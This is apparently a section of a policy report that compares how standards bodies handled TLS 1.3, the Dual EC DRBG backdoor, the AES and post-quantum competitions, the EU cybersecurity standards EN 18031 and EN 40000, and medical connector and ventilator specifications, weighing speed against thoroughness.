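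Financial firms had a different objection. TLS 1.3 drops an older method of exchanging keys that let companies decrypt copies of traffic on their own networks, for example to look for intruders. TLSeminar's *Understanding and Securing TLS* reproduces a message on the subject from Andrew Kennedy of BITS, the technology policy division of a US financial industry association, and warns that losing the method might slow adoption. The working group did not restore it. Later in 2018 ETSI, the European standards organisation for telecommunications, published a variant for internal networks that allows such decryption. This resembles the forum shopping that Lerner and Tirole described.

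TLS 1.3 was widely adopted despite the long process. By mid-2024, six years after publication, about 70 per cent of the sites in SSL Pulse supported it. About 90 per cent had supported TLS 1.2 in early 2018, but that version was ten years old by then. Browser makers and large hosting companies had tested the drafts of TLS 1.3 on live traffic and could enable it for many users at once.

The analysis missed a flaw that Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron demonstrated in 2019. If two devices share a key in advance, an attacker could trick one of them into connecting to itself. The flaw affects few users, and ordinary web browsing does not depend on keys shared this way.

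### Other differences between the two standards

The IEEE started the 802.11 project in 1990 and took seven years over the standard, longer than the IETF took over TLS 1.3, so haste does not explain why WEP was so much worse. The committee had time for an outside review but did not arrange one.

The two standards also come from different periods. In the 1990s US export controls limited the strength of encryption products, and the automated tools that researchers used on TLS 1.3 did not exist or could not yet handle such a complex protocol. Van der Merwe, who helped with some of the TLS 1.3 analyses and so is not a neutral judge of the new approach, accepts that patching was a natural way to develop the earlier versions of TLS. But even without these tools, a cryptographer could have seen in 1997 that WEP's checksum was unsuitable.

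Openness is another difference, since the IETF publishes its drafts for free and anyone may join its mailing lists. But it wrote TLS 1.2 under the same rules, and that version had serious flaws. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025), which draws lessons for AI from computer security, cites the security specialist Bruce Schneier's warning that open code improves security only if people study it and developers fix the faults quickly. Most of the research on TLS appeared after the attacks of 2009 to 2012 drew attention to it.

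Comparing TLS 1.2 with TLS 1.3 removes some of these differences, because the same body wrote both under the same rules. But the IETF's invitation to researchers, better tools and growing academic interest all came at about the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

Waiting was also riskier for Wi-Fi users than for websites. While the IETF revised TLS 1.3, websites could keep using TLS 1.2, which was reasonably safe if their operators switched off its weak options. Wi-Fi users in 2002 had to rely on WEP, which anyone with free software could break, unless they added separate encryption, as Borisov and colleagues recommended. The case for publishing early was therefore much stronger for WPA than for TLS 1.3.

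## NIST's cryptographic standards: a compromised generator and open competitions

The weaknesses in WEP and TLS were mistakes, but somebody very probably planted the one in Dual EC DRBG, a method of generating random numbers that NIST included in guidance it published in 2006. The method also appeared in the international standard ISO/IEC 18031. Specialists objected before and after NIST published it, but NIST kept it for seven years. NIST also ran the public competition that produced AES, the cipher that replaced RC4 in Wi-Fi.

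Encryption needs keys that nobody can guess. To make them, a computer collects a little true randomness, for instance from irregularities in its hardware, and stretches it with an algorithm called a pseudorandom number generator. The generator holds a secret number, its state, from which it calculates each output and then the next state. A web server sends some of this output unencrypted when it opens a TLS connection. An eavesdropper who could work out the state from that output could calculate every later output, including secret keys.

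### How the constants could hide a back door

Dual EC calculates its outputs and states from two public constants, P and Q. Whoever chose P and Q could have known a hidden relation between them that reveals the state.

A toy version shows how, using only remainders after division by 23. Let Q be 5, P be 10 and the secret state be 7. The generator raises 5 to the seventh power and outputs the remainder, 17. It then raises 10 to the seventh power and keeps the remainder, 14, as its new state. Someone who sees the 17 should have no way to find the 14. But the designer picked 10 because it is the remainder of 5 to the third power. The designer can therefore raise 17 to the third power, which gives 4,913, and take the remainder to get the new state, 14. From there the designer can calculate the next output, 13, without learning that the first state was 7. This works because raising 5 to the seventh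 power and then the third gives the same result as raising it to the third and then the seventh.

With numbers this small, anyone could find the secret 3 by trial and error. Dual EC uses points on an elliptic curve instead, and nobody knows a practical way to find the number that links Q to P. But a designer who starts with that number can easily calculate a matching pair, and users cannot tell from the constants whether the designer did so. Dual EC also drops 16 bits of each output, but an attacker can recover them in at most 65,536 guesses.

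### From the NSA into three standards

The method came from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's secret communications and also intercepts foreign ones. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, reconstructed the method's history, partly from emails and drafts that NIST had to release. The NSA contributed Dual EC to a draft by X9, the US financial industry's standards committee, and NIST supplied the editor and two other generators. Bernstein and his co-authors know of no document published at the time that named the NSA as the source.

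An ISO/IEC subcommittee was already writing its own standard on random numbers, which did not include Dual EC. In 2003, 19 of the 24 voting countries approved the draft. The United States objected to the whole document and supplied a 153-page replacement modelled on the unfinished X9 text. The subcommittee switched to the American material and published ISO/IEC 18031, including Dual EC, in 2005.

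NIST prepared its own version, Special Publication 800-90, alongside the X9 standard. It released a draft in December 2005, allowed six and a half weeks for comments and published the final text in June 2006, with Dual EC as one of four generators.

By then, NIST had heard two objections. In March 2006 the Norwegian cryptographer Kristian Gjøsteen showed that Dual EC's output was biased, and in May two researchers in Eindhoven strengthened his result. Discarding more bits of each output would have reduced the bias. Specialists later realised that it would also have made the back door impractical. The NSA told NIST that the fix was unnecessary, and NIST accepted this. Gjøsteen had missed the deadline for comments, but that does not explain NIST's decision, because NIST acted on another late comment that arrived on 31 March.

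The other objection concerned the constants. In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked a contributor to the X9 draft where one of them, Q, came from. The contributor replied that the NSA had rejected generating it in a standard, checkable way and that he was not allowed to discuss this publicly. In January 2005 two employees of the cryptography company Certicom filed a patent application that described the back door. Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported the problem to X9 that year. The NSA answered that it had generated the constants "in a secure, classified way" and that existing devices already used them. NIST then added instructions for users who wanted to generate their own constants, but advised against doing so.

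Ferguson and his colleague Dan Shumow described the back door at a cryptography conference in August 2007. When Bruce Schneier repeated the warning in *Wired*, NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret number and would not withdraw the method. A revision in March 2007 had already made the back door easier to use. The 2006 version of Dual EC let users mix extra input into the state, which often blocked the attack, but the revision added a calculation that made the attack work again. NIST's official reason for the change was to protect past outputs if someone stole the state. Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler change that would have done this without helping an attacker.

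In September 2013 *The New York Times* and other newspapers reported on classified memos that Edward Snowden had leaked. According to the *Times*, the memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. Within days, NIST advised against using Dual EC. It later removed the generator from the draft of a revised edition (NIST, 2014), and the final version came out in 2015. No outsider has published the secret number, so the evidence that the NSA kept it is circumstantial. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said in 2014 that the agency had wanted Dual EC for its own use and expected nobody else to choose something so slow.

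### Why products used it

Dual EC was thousands of times slower than the alternatives, so developers had little technical reason to choose it, but certification gave them a commercial one. US agencies buy encryption products that a laboratory has validated against NIST's requirements. A product with Dual EC could pass only if it included the NSA's constants, which made the advice on generating new constants largely useless to vendors. NIST validated more than 50 products that contained Dual EC.

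A validated product could include Dual EC without anyone using it. A bug in one validated version of OpenSSL made the software fail its self-test whenever Dual EC was switched on. The laboratory had not noticed, and apparently no customer had complained. RSA Security, by contrast, made Dual EC the default in its BSAFE library, which other companies built into their products. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that included making Dual EC the default. RSA denied knowingly adopting a flawed generator.

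Bernstein, Lange, Niederhagen and other researchers tested whether the back door worked in practice by replacing the constants in several libraries with a pair whose secret they knew. Using a cluster of 16 processors, they broke a TLS connection made with one version of BSAFE in under three seconds. Breaking a connection took about an hour with another version and up to three hours with Microsoft's library.

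The network equipment maker Juniper had chosen its own Q for the Dual EC generator in its ScreenOS firewalls. In December 2015 it disclosed that intruders had altered the software, and researchers found that the intruders had replaced Q in 2012. This would have let them decrypt customers' traffic on the firewalls' private connections. Juniper had intended to pass the output through a second generator, which would have blocked the attack, but a programming error skipped that step. Because the design's security depended entirely on one replaceable constant, customers were exposed to someone other than the NSA.

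### What NIST's advisers found

NIST asked its outside advisory board, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to investigate, and the board recruited seven experts. *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014) contains the board's findings and the experts' individual reports. The experts had about two months and could not see some documents that were still awaiting legal clearance.

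Edward Felten of Princeton University found that NIST had nobody with expertise in elliptic curves when it wrote the guidance. Its cryptographers were short of time and concentrated on the generators they knew best. In an early draft, Kelsey wrote that he had reached the limit of his competence and asked for help from, among others, "one of the NSA guys".

The law required NIST to consult the NSA, but not to follow its advice. Felten concluded that NIST had deferred to the NSA on both objections, and that either one should have led it to remove Dual EC. A NIST staff member told the experts that NIST had asked whether a back door was likely, when it should have asked whether to include a method that could have one. NIST had also told the experts that it kept the original design because the Defense Department was already using it.

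NIST also kept poor records. Steven Lipner of Microsoft found that it had handled objections informally, so years later it could hardly show what it had decided or why. Bart Preneel, a cryptographer at KU Leuven, said there was too little evidence to tell whether NIST had been complicit or merely negligent. Felten believed that it had acted in good faith.

Haste explains little of what went wrong with Dual EC. X9 had been working on random numbers since 1998 and added Dual EC in 2003, three years before NIST published its standard. NIST knew about the possible back door for at least a year before publication and kept the method for six years after the public warning. The shortage of staff time mattered, because overworked people are more likely to accept an expert's assurance, but with a later deadline they would still have relied on the same expert.

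Secrecy did more damage. X9 charged for its standards, as the IEEE had for WEP, and Kelsey later called its public review "not very public". The NSA also kept the origin of the constants secret. Even so, the essential facts reached NIST. Its staff could have generated new constants in public or dropped one of the four generators without understanding elliptic curves in depth. But they were not willing to overrule the NSA, which had more expertise and an interest in weak encryption.

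Dual EC therefore closely fits the definition of capture. One participant benefited from a clause that stayed in despite sound objections that no one answered on technical grounds. The other members of X9 had little reason to oppose Dual EC, because they could include it without giving up their own designs. Felten observed that standards committees often accept a proposal from one determined member if it "seems harmless". Some companies then built products from the X9 draft, and the NSA's side used those products as an argument against changing the draft.

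The Visiting Committee recommended that NIST employ more cryptographers, keep better records and be free to reject the NSA's advice. It also urged NIST to hold open competitions where appropriate, as it had for AES.

### How AES was chosen

By the 1990s the US government's standard cipher, DES, had become too weak because a purpose-built machine could try every possible 56-bit key. The NSA had helped to shorten the key in the 1970s. NIST announced a search for a replacement in January 1997 and issued a formal call for entries in September. Entrants had to publish their complete designs and agree to let anyone use the winner without paying royalties.

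NIST accepted 15 ciphers in 1998. Competing teams had the skill and the motive to find faults in each other's work. Cryptographers broke MAGENTA, Deutsche Telekom's entry, during the first conference. NIST reduced the field to five in August 1999. It selected Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, in October 2000, published its reasons, and issued the standard in November 2001.

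The competition combined testing with a timetable because NIST set the date of each decision and entered no design of its own. NIST could use published attacks to identify weak designs, whereas the neutral party in Farrell and Simcoe's model has to choose at random. No entrant could gain by holding out, because none had a vote. The method needs several good designs and agreement on what counts as a failure. Cryptographers agree that a design fails if an attack works faster than trying every key.

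The four-year wait for AES prolonged reliance on weak or slow ciphers. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, used a custom machine to find a DES key in 56 hours. Until AES was ready, NIST relied on Triple DES, which applies DES three times and runs slowly. Preneel argued that NIST had approved this stopgap too late.

### Replacing public-key cryptography

AES encrypts data with a key that both sides already share. Computers mostly use public-key methods such as RSA and elliptic curves to agree on that key and to sign messages. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break these methods. NIST announced a search for replacements in 2016 and planned three to five years of public analysis.

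| | AES | Post-quantum cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| Formal call | September 1997 | December 2016 |
| Accepted entries | 15 | 69 |
| Later rounds | 5 finalists in 1999 | 26 candidates in 2019; 7 finalists and 8 alternates in 2020 |
| First selection | October 2000: Rijndael | July 2022: Kyber, Dilithium, Falcon and SPHINCS+ |
| First standards | November 2001 | August 2024 |
| Time from call to standard | 4 years 2 months | 7 years 8 months |

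Researchers broke several of the 69 entries within weeks, but two failures came much later. Rainbow, a signature method first proposed in 2005, was one of three signature finalists when Ward Beullens of IBM broke its smallest version in February 2022, using about a weekend of computation on a laptop. SIKE, a method for agreeing on keys, reached a fourth round that NIST opened in July 2022 for further candidates. At the end of that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack that broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. The attack relied on a 1997 theorem that specialists had overlooked.

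If NIST had chosen its signature methods in 2020, when it named the finalists, it might have standardised Rainbow. The extra two years helped, but partly by luck, since nothing guaranteed that Beullens would finish his attack before NIST made its choice. SIKE's underlying method had been public for eleven years before an attack broke it.

Competitions have not ended suspicion of the NSA. Daniel Bernstein, who had entered several designs, sued NIST in 2022 for records of its dealings with the NSA. He later accused NIST of overestimating the security of the smallest version of Kyber, but NIST disputed this. Outsiders can check both sides' arguments because Kyber, unlike Dual EC, has publicly known designers and no constant with a secret origin.

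### Standards, use and attacks in 2026

The 2024 standards renamed the winners. ML-KEM, based on Kyber, lets two computers agree on a key. ML-DSA, based on Dilithium, and SLH-DSA, based on SPHINCS+, produce signatures. In March 2025 NIST selected HQC as a backup for ML-KEM. Falcon's standard, FN-DSA, was apparently still unfinished in late November 2026, when a panel of cryptographers listed only ML-KEM and ML-DSA as NIST's current lattice-based standards.

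ML-KEM spread quickly, by the same route as TLS 1.3. Martin (2026) reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that ML-KEM protected about 70 per cent of the browser traffic reaching the internet company Cloudflare.

AI systems now find attacks too. In July 2026 a Claude model from the AI company Anthropic found a way to recover the key of HAWK-256, a small test version of a signature method that NIST was still evaluating. According to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026), recovering the key took three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. The model also found a way to run an attack on a shortened AES 200 to 800 times faster. That attack covers only seven of the cipher's ten rounds and still needs an impractical amount of data, so the full cipher remains safe 25 years after its publication.

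Another result concerns the new standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Both rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and gain speed by giving the grids extra structure. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that larger keys would add much less security against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed. At the sizes in use, however, the attack is far slower than older ones. It would take more than 2<sup>1000</sup> operations (a number with over 300 digits) even against the lowest security levels.

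The panel expected researchers to improve the attack but could not say whether it would ever threaten the standards. It advised organisations to continue the move to post-quantum cryptography and urged NIST to standardise more varied designs, even if they are less efficient. NIST had faced that trade-off in 2022, when it dropped FrodoKEM, a slower candidate that uses lattices without the extra structure. NIST chose HQC partly because it does not depend on lattices.

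### The cost of waiting

An eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once the means exist. NSA (2026) warned on 2 December that adversaries were already doing this. A standard from 2024 can't protect a message recorded in 2018. Some medical and diplomatic records must stay secret for decades, so the years NIST spent on evaluation increased the damage a future quantum computer could do.

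Discoveries in 2026 raised that cost. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies nevertheless moved up their own systems' migration by several years, to the first half of 2027. The NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up too, ahead of a 1 January deadline (Otto, 2026).

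Recorded traffic endangers key agreement more than signatures, because forging a signature in 2035 does not reveal a message from 2018. Replacing signature methods becomes urgent where manufacturers build signature checking into hardware that they cannot easily update. NIST could probably have finished a key-agreement standard first, but it published all three standards on the same day.

Companies began using candidate algorithms without waiting for NIST to finish. In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on live connections alongside an established elliptic-curve method, so an attacker had to break both. When SIKE was broken three years later, those connections were still as safe as ordinary ones. Google's Chrome browser began using a draft version of Kyber in the same way in 2023, a year before NIST published the final standard, ML-KEM.

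## Cybersecurity of radio equipment: European standards written to a legal deadline

NIST set its own timetable for its competitions and could add a round when it wanted more analysis. CEN and CENELEC had less freedom with EN 18031, a set of three standards on the cybersecurity of connected devices, because an EU law fixed the date when manufacturers would need them. EN 18031 is therefore the closest precedent for the AI Act standards. In both cases, European committees had to write the first harmonised standards in their field while companies waited.

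### A rule that moved to wait for its standards

The EU's Radio Equipment Directive covers products that communicate by radio, such as phones, routers and smart watches. Some of its requirements apply only to product types that the Commission names. In October 2021 the Commission named the types that would have to meet three cybersecurity requirements. Its regulation was published in January 2022 and was to apply from 1 August 2024. It required internet-connected devices not to harm networks, devices that process personal data to protect privacy, and devices that transfer money to protect users from fraud.

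The European Commission requested standards on 5 August 2022 and set a deadline of 30 September 2023, less than 14 months later and under half the average drafting time for a harmonised standard. CEN and CENELEC asked for at least nine more months. Companies could comply without a standard, but *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2444* (2023) called doing so "very cumbersome" and postponed the duties by a year, to 1 August 2025. The EU later postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties as well.

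CEN and CENELEC published EN 18031 in August 2024, and the Commission cited it on 28 January 2025. The drafting took two years and the citation about five months. Both steps were faster than average, but the standard still came out in the month when the duties were originally due to begin. Without the postponement, manufacturers would have had no time to apply it and no presumption of conformity.

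The extra year also had a drawback for users. The Commission had introduced the duties because it was concerned that these products lacked protection, and the delay let manufacturers keep selling unprotected devices, many of which will stay in use long after 2025.

### The restrictions on EN 18031

The European Commission found parts of EN 18031 too weak to satisfy the law. Its *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138* (2025) cited all three standards in the series but excluded those parts from the presumption of conformity.

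The password restriction has the widest reach. All three parts of EN 18031 let manufacturers give users the option of not setting or using a password. The Commission considered that this left the risk of unauthorised access unresolved, so a device that offers the option loses the presumption of conformity.

Another restriction covers toys and childcare equipment such as baby monitors. Part 2 of the standard accepts several kinds of access control, and the Commission objected that some might not work with parental control. Under discretionary access control, for example, the owner of a piece of data decides who else may use it, and in a toy that owner could be the child's account. These products keep the presumption only if a parent or guardian can control access.

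Part 3 covers equipment that handles money. It lists several ways to secure software updates, including digital signatures, secure connections and access control. The Commission decided that none of them was sufficient alone to protect financial assets. A signature shows who issued an update, but does not stop an attacker from reinstalling an older signed version with a known flaw. Manufacturers can avoid the password and parental-control restrictions by changing their designs, but the restriction on updates applies whatever the design. A maker of payment equipment therefore probably cannot rely on the standard's criteria for updates, whichever method it uses.

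The last restriction excludes the sections headed "rationale" and "guidance", because they explain the requirements and give examples but contain no specifications. Olaf Wilmsmeier, an industry expert whom Van Bocxlaer (2025) interviewed for *New Cybersecurity Rules for Radio Equipment*, thought this restriction was easy for manufacturers to observe but the others needed more attention.

A manufacturer that follows a cited standard within its restrictions may assess its own product and declare that it complies. Otherwise it needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent assessor that a national government has authorised, according to CAICT's *The European Commission has incorporated EN 18031 into the harmonized standard*. Under the restrictions, a device that works without a password can therefore still be sold, but its maker must first convince a notified body that it is secure.

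The short timetable may not explain these weaknesses. Security specialists had long known the dangers of missing passwords, and a committee with another year might still have kept the option of having no password because it makes products easier to set up. The range of products probably contributed too, and according to Wilmsmeier it caused CEN and CENELEC considerable problems in drafting. A requirement that suits a payment terminal may be excessive for a light bulb, so a standard covering both tends to leave choices to the manufacturer. The password option suited manufacturers, but that alone does not show that they captured the drafting process.

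The Commission could instead have refused to cite EN 18031 until CEN and CENELEC corrected it. Technical changes would normally have required another vote, and only six months remained before the duties began. Citing the standard with restrictions preserved both the legal check and the start date, but the flawed clauses remained in the published text, so manufacturers had to read the standard alongside the Commission's decision.

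### Assessors and readiness in August 2025

The date of citation left manufacturers little time to prepare. Five days earlier, LightingEurope, the lighting industry's association, had urged the Commission in *Radio Equipment Directive* (2025) to speed up publication. Companies that had designed products to the August 2024 text learned only in January whether they could declare conformity themselves. Those that could not had six months to redesign the product or obtain a certificate.

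At least one assessor was also late. The British certification company BSI (2025) announced on 18 August, 17 days after the new requirements took effect, that it had become a notified body for them. Manufacturers could go to other notified bodies, so this does not prove there was a shortage. But the testing company Nemko advised manufacturers to consult a notified body because the standard was new and its citation restricted, so demand may have extended beyond the companies that legally needed a certificate.

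CIE's *ByteSnap Design unveils EN 18031-1 security compliance tool* reported that many manufacturers were running into difficulties only after the deadline, as new products approached launch or assessment. Nemko and ByteSnap both sell compliance services, so they have a reason to emphasise the difficulties. Reliable figures on assessment prices, waiting times and the number of certificates are scarce, so the total cost of the restrictions is uncertain.

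### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU is already replacing the radio equipment rule with the Cyber Resilience Act. The Act, adopted in October 2024, sets cybersecurity requirements for almost all connected hardware and software and applies in full from 11 December 2027. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/339* (2026) repeals the radio equipment rule on the same day because the Act covers all of its requirements. The rule will then have applied for about 28 months, slightly less than the 30 months between the request for EN 18031 and its citation.

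The Commission plans to remove EN 18031 from its list of cited standards after the repeal, according to its *Commission Delegated Regulation repealing Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/30* (2026). But IBF Solutions' *Current status of standardisation for the Cyber Resilience Act* reports that the EN 40000 series, the general standards for that act, takes many of its requirements from EN 18031.

The new task is much larger. In its *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025), the European Commission asked CEN, CENELEC and ETSI for standards on 41 subjects. Fifteen are general, such as secure updates and vulnerability handling, and 26 concern particular products, such as browsers, routers and smart door locks.

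| | Radio equipment rule | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Request for standards | 5 August 2022 | 3 February 2025 |
| Original deadlines for the standards | 30 September 2023 | 30 August 2026, 30 October 2026 and 30 October 2027 |
| First publication | August 2024 | 18 November 2026 |
| Original date of the duties | 1 August 2024 | 11 December 2027; reporting duties from 11 September 2026 |
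| Current date of the duties | 1 August 2025 | Unchanged |

The 2026 deadlines have moved. CEN, CENELEC and ETSI reported in December 2025 that the timing of some work had changed. The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request amending Commission Implementing Decision C(2025)618* (2026) proposed a two-month extension because of "procedural and technical complexities", and on 10 November 2026 the Commission granted three months. The two general standards due in August, on principles and on vulnerability handling, are now due around the end of November, and the product standards around the end of January 2027. The deadline for the other 13 general subjects remains 30 October 2027.

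The first standard, EN 40000-1-2, appeared on 18 November 2026 with a companion document on vocabulary. More than 30 others are in preparation, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. EN 40000-1-2 describes how a manufacturer should manage security risks from a product's design to the end of its life. It requires the manufacturer to assess the risks and choose suitable measures, but a later part, EN 40000-1-4, will specify the measures themselves.

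IBF Solutions reports that the Commission has no plans to cite EN 40000-1-2, the first published standard, so it will help companies organise their work but give them no presumption of conformity. IBF Solutions expects EN 40000-1-3, on vulnerability handling, to be the only general standard that gives one. Slides from CEN-CENELEC (2026) describe a similar division, with high-level activities in EN 40000-1-2 and criteria suitable for a presumption in EN 40000-1-3. In EN 18031, by contrast, explanations and requirements were in one text, and the Commission had to separate them through a restriction.

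ETSI is writing many of the product standards. In August 2026 it released 17 drafts for Enquiry, with comments due between mid-September and mid-November depending on the product (Poireault, 2026, *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*). ETSI expected to finish the standards in December, so it would have about six weeks to deal with comments on the last drafts and complete the approval procedure.

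### Lessons from EN 18031

The Commission started the new standards earlier relative to the law, publishing its *Draft standardisation request to European Standards Organisations* (2024) for comment in April 2024, six months before the EU adopted the Act. The standards bodies and manufacturers have 34 months between the final request and the date when the Act applies in full, compared with 24 under the original radio equipment timetable. The draft also required the standards bodies to take account of the radio equipment work and to report on progress every six months, so that the Commission would learn of delays sooner.

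The Commission now also examines drafts repeatedly before publication. According to the minutes in its *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity* (2026), it was finishing its third assessment of the draft on principles in June, and other drafts were reaching their second or third. These assessments take time, but if the Commission finds a weakness like the password option, the committee can still correct the text. With EN 18031, manufacturers learned of the Commission's objections only when it cited the finished standard.

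Product standards may also avoid the problem Wilmsmeier described, since a standard for password managers can be stricter than one for every connected device. Writing so many at once risks contradictions between them. By June 2026 the committees had agreed on common approaches to cryptography and secure updates, and ETSI had prepared a shared outline for its texts. The Commission was also preparing a second request to cover products outside the listed categories.

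Manufacturers will still have little time before the legal date. If the product standards arrive at the end of January 2027 and citation takes 0.7 years, the average for 2026, manufacturers will have about two months to apply them. If citation takes five months, as it did for EN 18031, they will have about five. The standards on the 13 general subjects are due on 30 October 2027, only six weeks before the Act applies. Even if the Commission cited them as quickly as EN 18031, it would not do so until spring 2028. The duty to report security problems to the authorities took effect two months before the first standard came out.

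Delay will affect some products more than others. Makers of most products may assess themselves with or without a cited standard. Among the products the Act lists as "important", those in Class I, which includes browsers and password managers, must be assessed by an outside notified body unless the maker follows a cited standard. Class II products need an outside assessor even if the maker follows one. If the Class I standards are late, makers of those products will need notified bodies, as makers of restricted radio equipment did in 2025.

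Governments are supposed to have enough notified bodies by the end of 2026, a year before the Act applies in full. In June 2026 the Commission was still working out how to accredit assessors where the standards did not yet exist. Members of its expert group warned that competition for assessors could intensify, partly because makers of ordinary products might also choose outside assessment. Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology industries, has asked the EU to let manufacturers of Class I products assess themselves until the product standards are available, and then to allow at least 12 months to apply them. This would ease pressure on assessors and standards committees, but during that period Class I products such as browsers and password managers could reach the market without a cited standard or an independent assessment.

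## Medical devices: a slow connector standard and a fast ventilator specification

Late cybersecurity standards leave manufacturers short of time and keep insecure products on sale. In hospitals, patients can die because a standard is late. International committees took 16 years to turn a European warning about hospital tubing into safer connectors. In March 2020, two people wrote Britain's first specification for emergency ventilators in one working day.

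### One connector for many tubes

For most of the twentieth century, hospital tubing commonly ended in a Luer connector, a small tapered fitting first made for syringes. Drips, spinal lines, feeding tubes and the hoses of blood pressure cuffs could all have one. Because the parts fit together, a nurse could connect a bag of liquid food to a drip by mistake. Compatibility was a hazard on the ward, although in the economists' models it is what everyone wants from a standard.

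Such mistakes can kill within hours. Liquid food blocks small blood vessels, and some drugs that are safe in a vein destroy the nerves of the spine. In 2001 an 18-year-old patient in Nottingham died after doctors injected vincristine, a cancer drug, into his spine. In 2006 a pregnant woman in Kansas and her unborn child died after a nurse connected her liquid food to a line in her vein.

In 2006 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, had nine misconnections in its database of serious incidents. Eight patients had died and the ninth had suffered permanent harm. A 2011 review by Simmons and colleagues in *Nutrition in Clinical Practice* found 116 published cases involving feeding tubes, with 21 deaths. The true numbers are certainly higher, because hospitals publish few of their errors.

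### Sixteen years from report to connector

In 1972, doctors reported in *The Lancet* that a patient had received milk through a vein. In 1996 a US standard called for feeding tubes that would not fit Luer connectors, but it was voluntary and misconnections continued. CEN set up a task group in 1997, which reported in 2000 that a single coronary care patient might be attached to devices with as many as 40 Luer connectors. The group recommended keeping the Luer for blood vessels and syringes and designing different connectors for everything else.

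The general requirements came out as a European standard in 2008 and as ISO 80369-1 in December 2010. The test methods followed in 2015. In 2016 ISO and IEC published the parts that specify connectors for feeding tubes, spinal lines, blood pressure cuffs and lines into blood vessels. The part on breathing equipment did not come out until 2024.

The work was hard partly because each new connector had to fit its own partner and nothing else. The committee had identified six uses, so it had to keep 15 pairs of connector types from fitting together. Changing one design meant checking the others again. Manufacturers can also make parts slightly too large or too small, and soft plastic can be forced into the wrong fitting, so the committee had to limit dimensions and materials. The Luer could hardly change, because hospitals everywhere already owned equipment that used it.

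These reasons explain the years after 2010 better than the years before. ISO 80369-1 sets out principles and a way to assess designs but contains no new connector, so testing can't account for most of the decade it took. Manufacturers had little to gain from hurrying. If one company had changed its feeding tubes on its own, they would not have fit other companies' equipment, and every company faced the cost of new tooling. In Farrell and Saloner's terms, many of the parties lost little by waiting, while patients, who lost the most, were not part of the negotiation.

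Testing found problems that would have been worse on the wards. The new feeding connector reversed the usual arrangement by putting the outer, wider half of the joint on the syringe. Liquid left in this wider tip could enter the tube when the halves were joined. The dosing error was a fraction of a millilitre, which is trivial for an adult but serious for a newborn receiving a tiny dose of medicine, so manufacturers developed a low-dose tip for small syringes.

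In 2009, before the standard existed, England's patient safety agency told hospitals to stop using Luer connectors for spinal injections by April 2011 and for epidurals by April 2013. Manufacturers responded with their own designs, which did not all fit each other, and many hospitals kept using Luer connectors. In January 2024, nearly eight years after ISO published the spinal connector standard, the NHS issued another national alert, which gave hospitals until January 2025 to complete the change.

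Adoption has been uneven elsewhere too. In September 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, was still writing to encourage hospitals to buy the new feeding connectors. Japan instead set dates by which manufacturers had to stop shipping the old ones. A hospital has to replace tubes, syringes and pump sets together, and patients arrive from other hospitals with the old type already in place. Adapters let the two types connect, but an adapter that joins the new system to a Luer connector brings back the hazard.

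Nobody can say how many deaths a faster committee would have prevented. If hospitals had adopted a 2008 connector as slowly as they adopted the 2016 one, they would have taken years to benefit. But each year of delay in publication also postponed when they could start adopting it.

### A ventilator specification written in a day

A ventilator pushes air and oxygen into the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe well enough alone. In early March 2020 the National Health Service (NHS) believed that covid-19 patients in England might need up to 90,000 beds with ventilators. It could find at most 7,400 machines, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into how government increased the number of ventilators* (2020). Approving a new ventilator could normally take 18 to 24 months.

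Ramani Moonesinghe, NHS England's national clinical director for critical care, and her husband, an engineer, wrote the first specification on 13 March. They did not consult more widely because they thought there was no time, according to *Module 5 Report* by Hallett (2026), the chair of the public inquiry into the pandemic. The health department published the specification the next day. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, issued its own version on 18 March.

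MHRA's *Specification for Rapidly Manufactured Ventilator System (RMVS)* (2020) sorted features into those a machine must have, those it should have and those it could have. A manufacturer could leave out a "should" feature if doing so saved significant time.

| Feature | Required | Desirable or optional |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing | The machine sets the rhythm | Support for patients who partly breathe for themselves |
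| Volume of each breath | One setting, 400 ml | 350 and 450 ml; a wider range |
| Oxygen in the gas | Two settings, 50–60% and 90–100% | 30–100% in steps of 10 points |
| Battery | 20 minutes | Longer running on exchangeable batteries |

The minimum machine was meant to stabilise a patient for a few hours, or up to a day in an extreme case. The MHRA considered full proof of compliance with ISO 80601-2-12, the international standard for critical care ventilators, unrealistic in the time available, and it did not require cleanroom manufacture. Makers who followed its rules on materials and cleanliness could skip chemical and particle tests of the air leaving the machine.

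The machine still needed a mechanical valve that opened if the pressure rose too high, and alarms for lost power, lost gas and a disconnected patient. Its gas hoses had to meet the existing connector standards, including fittings that cannot be swapped between gases. The regulator thus kept the kind of protection that feeding tubes had lacked for decades. It also set a minimum standard of performance, because it judged that a weaker machine would probably give no benefit and might do harm.

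### Three weeks of revision

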